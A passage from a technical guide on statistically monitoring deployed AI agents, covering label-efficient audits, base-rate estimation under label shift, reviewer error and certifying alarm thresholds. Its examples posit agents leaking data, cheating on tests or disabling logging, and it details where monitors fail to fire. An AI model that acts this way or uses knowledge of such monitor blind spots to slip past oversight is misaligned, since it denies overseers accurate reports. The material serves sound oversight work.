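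The running average also reacts slowly after a long quiet period. If the error rate has been 5% for 40 weeks and rises to 15%, the average since the start takes another 40 weeks to reach 10%. With only four weeks of history, it would take four more weeks. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation for a package that implements such tests, points out this problem and recommends averaging over recent batches instead. When a new task type arrives, the team can also start a new test for it, as long as it counts each test's chance of a false alarm toward the total.

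#### Adding labels from a model

Human labels are scarce, but a language model can label thousands of cases. Those labels will be wrong in ways the team can't predict, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the human labels to correct them. In the simplest version:

estimated error rate = model's figure for unreviewed cases + (human figure − model's figure) for reviewed cases

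Suppose the labelling model marks the monitor wrong on 4% of the unreviewed cases. On a random sample that people also reviewed, the model marks the monitor wrong on 5% and the people on 3%. The model's rate is two points too high on that sample, so the estimate is 4% + (3% − 5%) = 2%. The full method also uses earlier data to adjust how much weight to give the model. Its limit on false alarms holds even if the model is bad at labelling, though a bad model won't save much time.

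In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model answered questions and was monitored using one human label and 15 model labels at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the tolerable level at step 280. The test using human labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the test using both kinds of label at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the combined test raised an alarm at about step 450 on average, so a good labelling model cut the delay by about a third compared with human labels alone. These tests mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

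The saving will probably be smaller for rare bad cases. If the labelling model overlooks the same cases as the monitor, only the human labels can correct it, and those may include no bad cases for weeks. The method is better suited to false alarms, which are common enough for both people and models to label in large numbers. Estimating the base rate from scores without labels requires stronger assumptions, which the next section covers.

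#### Deciding when to buy more labels

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) shows that it is risky to save reviews by auditing only when a drift test raises an alarm. The test can miss a fall in accuracy, and the team then never collects the labels that would reveal it. The paper proves that this policy can't offer any useful guarantee in the worst case, whatever drift test it uses.

The MLDEMON rule never stops collecting labels. It ranks today's drift score against all earlier ones, and the higher the rank, the shorter the gap between labels. The label budget determines the shortest gap, and the amount of error the team can tolerate determines the longest. A simplified version for the coding system might audit one task in 500 at the lowest drift score and one in 100 at the highest. If today's score is higher than 75% of earlier ones, the gap is 500 − 0.75 × 400 = 200 tasks, or 50 audits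 a day. If the team only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit, MLDEMON also collects fewer labels when the current estimate is far from that limit.

Ginart and colleagues compared MLDEMON with auditing at fixed intervals and with auditing only after a drift alarm. They used eight data streams, including spam emails and a face-recognition task in which more and more people wore masks. Overall, MLDEMON gave the best accuracy for a given number of labels. Auditing only after a drift alarm usually beat auditing at fixed intervals, but was sometimes much worse.

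MLDEMON's guarantees assume that the work changes gradually. When 4,000 administration tasks appear overnight, the team should raise the audit rate for the new task type straight away, without waiting for the drift score to climb. It should also record the new rate, because labels collected at a varying rate need weights too.

### A simulation in which only the audits found the problem

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, simulated a company that uses automated test scores to decide which product changes to release. The company releases changes with high scores without checking their effect on users, drops those with low scores and tests the rest on users first. It therefore learns the real effect only of changes with middling scores. A system that reviews only alarms has the same kind of gap in its evidence, although its labels come from the top of the score range.

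Partway through the simulation, very high test scores stopped indicating better results for users, as if developers had learned to game the test. The company was releasing about 19 changes per period. The share of changes that had no benefit or did harm rose from about 6% before this shift to 31% after it, although the rule was supposed to keep it below 10%.

| | Watching only the middling changes | Randomly auditing 40% of released changes |
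|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the test detected the break | 1.7% | 96% |
| Runs with a false alarm before the break | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The cheaper monitor was less likely to raise an alarm after the break than before it. The audits revealed the problem after a median of 3.5 periods, and harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run.

The audits found the problem quickly because it was so common. The company audited 40% of 19 changes, or about 8 per period, so it needed fewer than 30 audits to detect a failure that affected nearly a third of its releases. After the coding team's workload changes, about 1 in 4,600 tasks without an alarm is bad, so 30 audits would almost certainly find no bad tasks. They could still reveal a sudden, widespread failure, such as an agent that has started to disable logging in a third of its tasks.

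### When the reviewers are wrong

All these calculations assume that reviewers label every case correctly. If they overlook 30% of the bad cases they open, 2,995 clean audits support a bound of 0.143%, not 0.1%. Labeling harmless tasks as bad can distort the estimates even more. If reviewers do this for 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks, 10,000 audits will produce about 10 false labels alongside 7 true ones, and the estimated base rate will more than double.

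Reviewers may also become less accurate when bad cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Later studies have qualified this result. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Perhaps people had pressed "no" out of habit and knew at once that it was a mistake. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting people correct their answers didn't solve the problem in harder searches that resembled baggage screening. Gur and colleagues (2003) found that varying the share of abnormal images from 2% to 28% had no significant effect on radiologists'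 accuracy. They measured accuracy by how well the radiologists ranked images from normal to abnormal, which can stay the same even if the radiologists become more reluctant to call anything abnormal.

The study closest to a real review team is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), which added mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal work of a breast-screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where about half showed cancer.

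People can also make the opposite mistake. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. If reviewers of AI agents behave this way, a team could see a steady base rate while the agents' behaviour was improving.

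Lyu and colleagues (2021), who included both Levari and Wolfe, studied why the two effects go in opposite directions and found that feedback mattered most. People who were told after each answer whether it was right tended to miss rare targets, while people who got no feedback widened the category. Reviewers of AI agents rarely find out what they missed, so they may be more likely to widen the category. But most of these experiments involved judgements that take seconds, so the percentages may not apply to someone who spends ten minutes reading an agent's transcript.

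To catch false labels, a second person can check every case that the first reviewer calls harmful, since there are only a few a day. The team should mix in a random sample of the cases that the first reviewer called harmless, so that the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer. Checking all the harmless cases twice would halve the number of audits. The sample also helps the team estimate how often two reviewers disagree. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that fraud investigators also disagree about the same case.

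To measure how often reviewers miss bad cases, the team can seed the review queue with known ones. Suppose it adds one a day for 30 days and reviewers catch 24. That suggests they catch 80% of the bad cases they open, so the team should divide its estimate of the base rate by 0.8. With only 30 seeded cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The 80% estimate will also be too high if seeded cases are easier to spot than real ones, which is a risk if they come from prompting a model to misbehave. The team must leave seeded cases out of the base-rate estimate, and reviewers shouldn't be able to distinguish seeded cases or random audits from ordinary alarms.

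Old cases can show whether the reviewers' standard has moved. Each month, the team can give the same 20 borderline cases, shuffled and under new file names, to reviewers who haven't seen them before. If an earlier group called 8 of them bad and the current one calls 14 bad, at least part of any rise in the base rate may come from the reviewers. Practice can also help. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people continue to miss fewer targets when they went back to searching for rare ones. For the coding team, that might mean starting each shift with ten known cases, half of them bad, which would use ten of its 110 reviews if one person does them all.

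## Estimating how common bad behaviour is in the new work

Random audits can take months to measure a base rate of 0.1%, while the monitor scores all 10,000 tasks every day. Several well-known methods infer the base rate from those scores without new labels. They assume pure label shift, in which only the base rate changes, and they work much better when bad cases are common. When a team monitors agents on a new type of task, bad cases are usually rare and the base rate is usually not the only thing that has changed.

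### From the alarm rate to the base rate

With a base rate p, a false-positive rate f and a detection rate d, the alarm rate is (1 − p) × f + p × d. This can be rearranged as

alarm rate = f + p × (d − f)

If nothing were bad, the alarm rate would be f, and bad cases raise it in proportion to how much more often they cause alarms than harmless ones do. Solving for p gives

p = (alarm rate − f) / (d − f)

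This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade answers, and estimates f and d from labelled cases. On the coding system's original day, the alarm rate is 1.069%, so the estimate is (1.069% − 1%) / (70% − 1%) = 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

The correction works well for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. On a labelled sample, the classifier had a detection rate of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, so the corrected estimate is 26.5%. The false-positive rate is rough because it comes from 8 false alarms among 137 harmless skills, but raising it from 2.5% to 11% would only lower the estimate from about 30% to 21%.

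The correction also depends on d − f, the gap between the monitor's detection rate and its false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this gap is small. In coding, the gap is 0.69, so an error in the alarm rate is multiplied by 1.4 in the estimate. For the web-console tasks described earlier, with a detection rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it is multiplied by 10.

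The rates must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that checks agents handling transactions. The judge detected about 20% of failure patterns, but its alarm rate was measured per turn of conversation, so the paper treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude. On one batch, the judge raised no alarms, so no correction could recover the number of failures.

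### Why the correction fails for rare events

Suppose harmless coding tasks change slightly, so that 1.1% of them raise an alarm instead of 1%. The team doesn't know this and keeps using 1% in the formula. The true base rate is still 0.1% and the detection rate is still 70%.

| Real false-positive rate | Alarm rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.969% | −0.045% |
| 1.0% | 1.069% | 0.100% |
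| 1.1% | 1.169% | 0.245% |

The change adds about 10 false alarms a day, no more than the normal daily variation, but it makes bad behaviour appear to have more than doubled. A change of the same size in the other direction makes the estimated number of bad tasks negative.

Chance causes similar errors. Even if the team knew f exactly, it would get 100 alarms or fewer on about a quarter of days, and the estimate would then be zero or negative. Averaging over a month fixes this, but not the uncertainty about f. If the team estimates f from 1,000 harmless calibration cases, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. This contributes a standard error of 0.46 points to the base-rate estimate, which is more than four times the true base rate.

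To estimate the base rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the team would need to measure f on about 320,000 harmless cases. It could get the same precision by labelling about 15,000 random tasks and counting the bad ones. So for events this rare, the correction needs about 20 times as many labels as the audits it was supposed to replace.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, calls a corrected count meaningless when only about one record in a thousand is a true case. It applies the correction only to records that passed a first screen, 78% of which were true cases. A review team could run a stronger checker on its alarms and correct that checker's count, but the result would leave out bad cases that never raised an alarm.

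Pinterest faces the same problem every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a random sample. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the model's positive labels wrong. Pinterest therefore labels the same items again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts before it accepts any unusual rise as real.

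Its rule of thumb is to start correcting once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. For the coding monitor, the false-positive rate is 94% of the alarm rate, so the correction is clearly necessary, but at that level it is also unreliable.

### Several kinds of bad behaviour

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the correction to any number of classes. Suppose the monitor has separate alarms for leaking data and for cheating on tests. From labelled cases, the team knows how often each kind of task raises each alarm:

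share of leak alarms = 0.6% × harmless + 60% × leaks + 5% × cheating

share of cheating alarms = 0.4% × harmless + 10% × leaks + 65% × cheating

Here, "harmless", "leaks" and "cheating" stand for the unknown shares of tasks, which add up to 100%. That makes three equations with three unknowns. The table of percentages is called a confusion matrix, and solving the equations means inverting it. With only two classes, harmless and bad, the method gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

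The monitor has to react differently to each class, but it doesn't have to be accurate, and its scores don't have to be probabilities. If leaks set off each alarm as often as cheating does, the equations can't separate the two. The labelled cases must also include every class that occurs in the new work, because the equations will count any kind of misbehaviour the team has never seen as something else.

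The solution can contain negative shares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and assigns every new case to the first. Solving the equations then gives shares of 133% for the first class and −33% for the second. Lipton and colleagues replace negative shares with zero, while Sipka and colleagues consider only shares between 0% and 100% and choose those that best explain the classifier's decisions. With two classes, both methods give the same answer, and a zero produced this way is not evidence that bad behaviour has stopped.

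### The expectation-maximisation method

An alarm count treats a score just above the threshold the same as the highest possible score. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker popularised a method in 2002 that uses every score. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976. It needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 6.5% of the old tasks to which the monitor gave a probability of 6.5% really were bad. It then works as follows:

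1. Start with the old base rate p as the first guess, q.
2. Update each new task's probability b of being bad, using Bayes' theorem:

   new probability = b × (q / p) / [b × (q / p) + (1 − b) × (1 − q) / (1 − p)]

3. Average the new probabilities over all tasks to get the next q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original b, until q stops changing.

Suppose the base rate in coding rises from 0.1% to 0.3% and nothing else changes. The monitor raises about 121 alarms that day. To simplify the arithmetic, let every task that raises an alarm have a 6.5% probability of being bad, and every other task 0.03%. In the first round, q equals p, so the probabilities stay the same and add up to about 10.9 bad tasks, or 0.109%, which becomes the next value of q. The second round gives 0.118%, and q keeps rising until it settles at 0.3%.

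With only two possible scores, this gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen correction, so its advantage comes from finer scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the two approaches are closely related and that the confusion-matrix method is less efficient because grouping the scores throws away information.

### Which method is more accurate

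Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, compared the methods on image classifiers. They proved that the expectation-maximisation (EM) method finds the best-fitting base rates, not just a local optimum. The accuracy of those rates depends heavily on calibration. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These results are for the most extreme shift and 8,000 images.

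| Calibration of the classifier | EM method | Confusion matrix, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Temperature scaling with bias correction | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number. This makes the classifier less overconfident but can leave its average probability for a class too high or too low. Bias correction adds an offset for each class, which reduced the EM method's error by a factor of more than 30. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method was more accurate than EM, but calibration hardly improved it.

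Alexandari and colleagues also recommend setting p to the monitor's average probability on the old labelled cases, instead of the share of those cases that were actually bad. If the monitor's probabilities average 0.2% on coding tasks when only 0.1% are bad, starting from 0.1% would make the method report a shift even if nothing had changed.

Researchers still disagree about which method is best. Sipka and colleagues found that their version of the confusion-matrix method usually beat EM with bias correction. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds a prior learned from the data and reports up to 40% less error than the best earlier methods on larger image collections. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports consistently better results than EM with a method that needs weaker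 calibration. That method counts each case under its most likely class, which would be a problem for the coding team. An average alarm is 93% likely to be harmless, so the count of bad tasks could easily come out as zero.

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the shift by changing how many images they drew from each class, which guaranteed label shift. Sipka and colleagues also tried two tasks with naturally uneven class shares, learning from web images and identifying plant species, where adapting the classifier raised accuracy by 1.1% and 3.4%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also tested covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. There, EM and two other methods designed for label shift did worse than averaging the calibrated probabilities. Knowing what kind of shift has happened therefore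 matters more than the choice of method.

A better monitor also makes the estimate more precise. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, calculated the precision of the best-fitting estimate when the distributions of scores are known exactly. With 100 cases and a base rate of 20%, the estimate's standard deviation was 10 percentage points for a classifier that ranks a bad case above a harmless one 76% of the time, and 4.6 points for one that does so 98% of the time.

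### Why a new task type breaks the assumption

Label shift is a reasonable assumption for diseases because an outbreak gives more people pneumonia without changing the symptoms it causes. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector whose positive results jump from 0.1% of patients to 5% over the winter, and they infer that pneumonia has probably become much more common.

The coding monitor's alarm rate rises similarly, from about 1% on coding to 6% on administration, but only because harmless administration tasks score higher. Lipton and colleagues warn that label shift fails when an unobserved factor affects both inputs and labels. Task type is such a factor, because it affects what an agent does and how likely the agent is to misbehave.

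If the team uses the rates for coding tasks on the 4,000 administration tasks, it estimates that (6.016% − 1%) / 69% = 7.3% of them are bad, or about 290 a day, when the true number is 1.

More data makes this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong estimate. After a month, the usual 95% interval would run from 7.1% to 7.5%. Resampling has the same weakness if it assumes that the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. To get an interval, it repeatedly resamples its papers and redraws its classifier's error rates. This accounts for the small size of the labelled sample, but the paper states that it assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs of comments.

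### How to find out that it has broken

The team can partly test the label shift assumption without new labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled cases to match the estimated base rate, then comparing the result with the new traffic. Suppose 0.1% of harmless coding tasks and 40% of bad ones score above a second, stricter threshold. If 7.3% of administration tasks were bad, about 120 a day should score above it. If only 20 do, the estimate can't be right. The test needs at least two thresholds, since some base rate can always explain a single alarm rate. It also fails if the monitor gives harmless administration tasks the same scores as bad coding tasks.

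Reviewed cases are better evidence. An estimate that 7.3% of administration tasks are bad implies that 85% of administration alarms come from bad tasks. If reviewers open five of those alarms at random and all are harmless, it is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of that would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the estimate were right. Random audits are slower but don't depend on the detection rate. If 7.3% of tasks were bad, reviewers auditing 46 random administration tasks in a day would find about three bad ones and have only a 3% chance of finding none.

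Reviews can also expose the smaller error in coding. If the base rate were really 0.245%, about 17 of the day's 117 alarms would be bad, but reviewers would find only about 7. Once they have opened every alarm, the team no longer needs f at all:

p = bad cases found among the alarms / (number of tasks × d)

For coding, this gives 7 / (10,000 × 0.7) = 0.1%, whatever the false-positive rate is. But the estimate relies entirely on the detection rate, d, being right. If d has fallen to 35% and the team still uses 70%, the estimate will be half the true base rate, and only random audits or tests with known bad cases can reveal the error.

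### A Bayesian estimate from few labels

Random audits give an unbiased estimate, but after a month it may be based on one bad case or none. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which base rates are plausible before the audits, and updates it with the results. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which works like a set of imaginary earlier audits. For administration, the team might use a prior equivalent to 1,000 audits with one bad case. If n real random audits then find k bad cases, the estimated base rate is

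(1 + k) / (1,000 + n)

The prior is centred on the 0.1% base rate for coding, but it is weak, with a 95% range from 0.003% to 0.37%. The team should also try a very different prior, such as a uniform one, to see how much the choice matters. A uniform prior treats every base rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The table shows 95% intervals after 30 days with 46 audits a day, or 1,380 in total.

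| Bad cases found | Prior based on coding | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% to 0.16% | 0.002% to 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.01% to 0.23% | 0.02% to 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.05% to 0.37% | 0.08% to 0.63% |

At the true rate of 0.025%, the audits have a 71% chance of finding no bad cases. If they find none, the team would report an estimate of 0.04% and an interval of 0.001% to 0.16% using the prior based on coding. The interval is wide under both priors, and its upper end depends noticeably on which one the team uses, so the report should state the choice. The calculation assumes that every task had the same chance of selection. If the team sampled high-scoring tasks more heavily, it needs a separate estimate for each score group, which it can then weight by group size and combine.

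The team can also use the suspicion scores in the estimate. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) sorts scores into bins and treats the base rate and the shares of harmless and bad cases that fall in each bin as unknown. The method finds the combinations that fit both the labelled cases and the new scores, so the interval reflects the limited size of both sets. Its intervals were narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labelled set grew relative to the new one, and they still contained the true value often enough.

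This method assumes that the scores of harmless cases and of bad cases keep their old distributions. For a new task type, the team would have to relax that assumption by giving the false-positive rate on administration its own wide prior, perhaps from 0.5% to 10%, instead of copying the rate from coding. The scores then add little information about the base rate, and the interval depends mostly on the audits. The resulting interval is wider than 7.1% to 7.5%, but much more likely to contain the true rate.

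### When to plan for a range

The team should stop relying on a single estimate of how common bad behaviour is if the plausible range for the false-positive rate, f, includes the alarm rate, because the data are then compatible with no bad behaviour. This is already true for coding when f is estimated from 1,000 calibration cases. The same applies if the random audits find only a few bad cases. Even with five, the 95% range for the expected number is about 1.6 to 11.7, a factor of seven.

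Instead, the team can choose a few base rates from across the interval and calculate what each would mean. For 4,000 administration tasks with a false-positive rate of 6% and an assumed detection rate of 70%, a day would look like this:

| Base rate | Bad tasks | Alarms | Precision | Bad tasks without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 240 | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| 0.05% | 2 | 241 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
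| 0.15% | 6 | 244 | 1.7% | 1.8 |

The number of alarms hardly changes, so the team can plan for the size of the queue without knowing the base rate. But missed cases range from about one every eight days to almost two a day. When the team [divides its reviews among task types], it should check that the plan is acceptable at both ends of that range.

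## Setting a new threshold and certifying its false-positive rate

The team may need months to find out how common bad behaviour is in administration, but it can set a threshold without knowing, because that takes only harmless cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as one case. It should be whatever costs the reviewers one review.
2. Collect a random sample of harmless cases from the new work.
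3. Sort their scores and choose the threshold by rank.
4. Count the false alarms on further harmless cases that had no part in choosing the threshold.

Suppose the team wants at most 1% of harmless administration tasks to raise an alarm. That would be about 40 false alarms a day, which fits within the 46 reviews left over from coding. (Whether administration should get that many reviews is a question for the next section.)

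### What counts as one case

False alarms on single steps add up over a task, as described earlier, while reviewers open the task only once. With n independent steps and a false-positive rate of p per step, the rate per task is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per step, this is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Steps within a task usually aren't independent, though. A task that handles passwords may raise alarms at several steps, so the same number of alarms affects fewer tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that without independence, the rate per task could be anywhere from p to n × p, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. For ten steps at 5% each, that range is 5% to 50%. Measuring the rate per step more precisely doesn't narrow it.

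The team can score each task by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold on those task scores, as SwarmReconGuard did with its streams. It then no longer matters how the steps within a task depend on each other. But 1,000 tasks of ten steps now count as 1,000 cases, not 10,000. The threshold also fits only tasks of similar length. If administration tasks grow from ten steps to thirty, their highest scores will tend to rise, even if the monitor scores each step as before.

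Retries have the same effect. In the AgentDojo experiment described earlier, one case consisted of ten attempts by the agent. The paper also recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. These are the figures for the monitor that reads only the visible text, with a 5% limit on false alarms:

| Attempts per case | Cases with an unsafe attempt | Of these, detected |
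|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| 3 | 31 | 6 (19%) |
| 5 | 33 | 3 (9%) |
| 10 | 38 | 2 (5%) |

More attempts give the monitor more chances both to catch an unsafe one and to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. The numbers are small, and the paper made this comparison after the main experiment. Still, a detection rate measured on single attempts doesn't reliably predict the rate for a system that retries.

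### How many harmless cases a limit needs

The strictest choice is to use the highest score among n harmless cases as the threshold. Imagine the top 1% of scores that harmless administration tasks could ever produce. If at least one of the n cases comes from that top 1%, the false-positive rate will be 1% or less. If none does, the threshold may be too low. As with random audits, the chance that n draws all miss a share a is (1 − a)^n. Keeping it at or below 5% requires

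n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This guarantee comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that caps one kind of error (here, false alarms) and then minimizes the other. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites Tong, Feng and Li (2018) for the sample-size requirement.

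With only 299 cases, the threshold will usually be stricter than necessary. A larger sample lets the team use a lower rank. The r-th highest score can be too low only if fewer than r of the n cases come from the top 1%. The team picks the largest r for which the binomial distribution gives this a probability of 5% or less. For a 1% limit and 4,000 administration tasks a day, that works out as follows:

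| Harmless cases | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 21st highest | 0.70% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 34 |

All four thresholds give about 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is no more than 1%. The extra cases let the team lower the threshold and catch more bad tasks while keeping the same confidence in that 1% limit.

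The safety margin lowers the detection rate somewhat. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* predicts whether a model will refuse a request. With a threshold certified for a 10% false-positive limit, it caught 77.8% of refusals and had a false-positive rate of 8.7%. An ordinary 10% threshold with no margin caught 81.3%, but its false-positive rate was 11.4%. Certification also doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. On AgentDojo, one monitor ranked attempts well but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its certified 5% threshold.

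The 95% confidence level applies to one threshold at a time. If the team certifies thresholds for ten task types from separate samples, the chance that at least one has a false-positive rate above its limit could be as high as 40%. To get 95% confidence in all ten together, the team can allow each a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% limit from 299 cases to 528.

The cases must also come from the same source as the future work. This condition failed when the AgentDojo threshold was applied to new user tasks. The cases must be independent too, and a team may not notice that they aren't if one nightly script produces hundreds of nearly identical administration tasks. In that case, the team could sample one task per script or treat each script as one case. Xiao's 192 calibration emails came from only 24 templates, which would be too few for even a 10% limit if each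 template counts once.

### Too few cases for any threshold

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* has an example in which the rule gave no threshold. The agents used the customer-management program SuiteCRM in a web browser, and the monitor predicted before each action whether the agent would fail its task. Each case consisted of a request template and all the runs based on it.

The monitor ranked a failing case above a successful one about 87% of the time. But only 23 independent templates were available for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. The paper's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor could not raise any alarms.

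That was the right outcome, because the highest of 23 scores can only support a limit on the false-positive rate no lower than about 12%. Counting individual actions would have hidden the shortage, since the test data contained 2,237 actions but only 28 templates with harmless runs.

An infinite threshold has a false-positive rate of 0% only because it flags nothing. The paper reports this result as "no threshold". A team without a usable threshold can accept a looser limit on false positives or collect more cases. Until it has a threshold, it can hold the new tasks or review them all.

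### A limit on average or with high confidence

The ordinary rank rule from the first section gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-positive rate within the limit only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit, it sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, rather than the fifth-highest used for the certified threshold. For a 1% limit, it needs only 99 harmless cases, compared with 299 for the certificate.

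Under the average rule, however, any single threshold has a 46% chance of a true false-positive rate above 1%. In one calibration set out of 20, the true rate would be above about 1.6%, or 63 false alarms a day, and the team has only 46 reviews for administration. The average rule may be good enough if the team can easily borrow reviewers, but if every extra alarm goes unread, the certificate is worth the additional cases it requires.

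Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on language model outputs, counting each whole output as one case. Their monitor raised an alarm at the first step whose score crossed a single threshold. They compared it with two sequential tests, which estimate a separate distribution of scores for each step and add up the evidence. The "bad" outputs were wrong solutions to maths problems in one experiment and harmful replies in the others.

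The single thresholds stayed within their limits, but one of the sequential tests exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by the model Mistral-7B. On maths problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions overall, but much later than the single thresholds, which flagged them about halfway through. On harmful replies, each approach did better on one of two datasets.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies on the dataset with a specially trained scorer, but less than 80% on the other dataset. When the researchers replaced a dedicated maths scorer with the model's own confidence in its words, the detection rate fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. So a single threshold is a sensible default, although Schirmer and colleagues warn that it ignores any tendency for scores to change as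 a task goes on.

### Tied scores

Because ties limit the choice of threshold, it matters whether a score exactly at the threshold raises an alarm. Suppose a language model scores administration tasks in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Of 1,000 harmless tasks, 3 score above 90 and 30 score exactly 90, so the fifth-highest score is 90. The monitor flags 0.3% of these tasks if it raises an alarm only above 90, and 3.3% if it also raises one at 90.

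The certificate requires the first version. When scores are tied, raising alarms only for scores strictly above the threshold keeps the false-positive rate within the limit, but the threshold may be much stricter than the team intended. In the worst case, the monitor never raises an alarm.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, encountered this problem with monitors that warn when an agent's run is heading for failure. Besides their main monitor, they tested finite-state models, which assign each run to one of a few states and give all runs in a state the same score. They trained 48 of these models directly on the data and set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but 25 of them raised no alarm on any test run.

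The paper explains the cause using another group of finite-state models, tested on browser tasks. The calibration set had 136 successful runs, and the rank rule allowed at most 12 of them to score above the threshold. Between 15 and 62 runs tied for the top score because they had reached the highest-risk state. The threshold therefore couldn't be lower than the top score, so no run could exceed it. The main monitor avoided this problem because it gave almost every run a different score.

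Ranking metrics did not reveal the problem, since these silent models kept 90% to 97% of the main monitor's ranking performance. A rounding error also hid part of the problem at first. The program was supposed to place the threshold just above the tied score, but low-precision arithmetic rounded it back down to that score. Several models then raised alarms on the tied cases, which inflated both their false-alarm and detection rates.

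The best remedy is a finer score. When Huang and colleagues allowed more states on one benchmark, the number of silent models fell from 13 of 24 to 1. A team with a language-model monitor could average several scores per task, use a second monitor to order tied cases, or even break ties at random. The team has to choose its rule before looking at the calibration scores and apply the same rule to new tasks.

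### Bad cases in the calibration set

The rank rule assumes that every calibration case is harmless. If reviewers overlook a harmful case with a high score, it takes one of the top ranks and raises the threshold.

A single bad case can distort the threshold most when the sample is smallest. With 299 cases, the threshold is the highest score, so if a bad case has that score, the monitor will flag only tasks that score even higher. If the team took 299 random tasks without reviewing any, the chance of including at least one bad task would be 26% for coding and 7% for administration.

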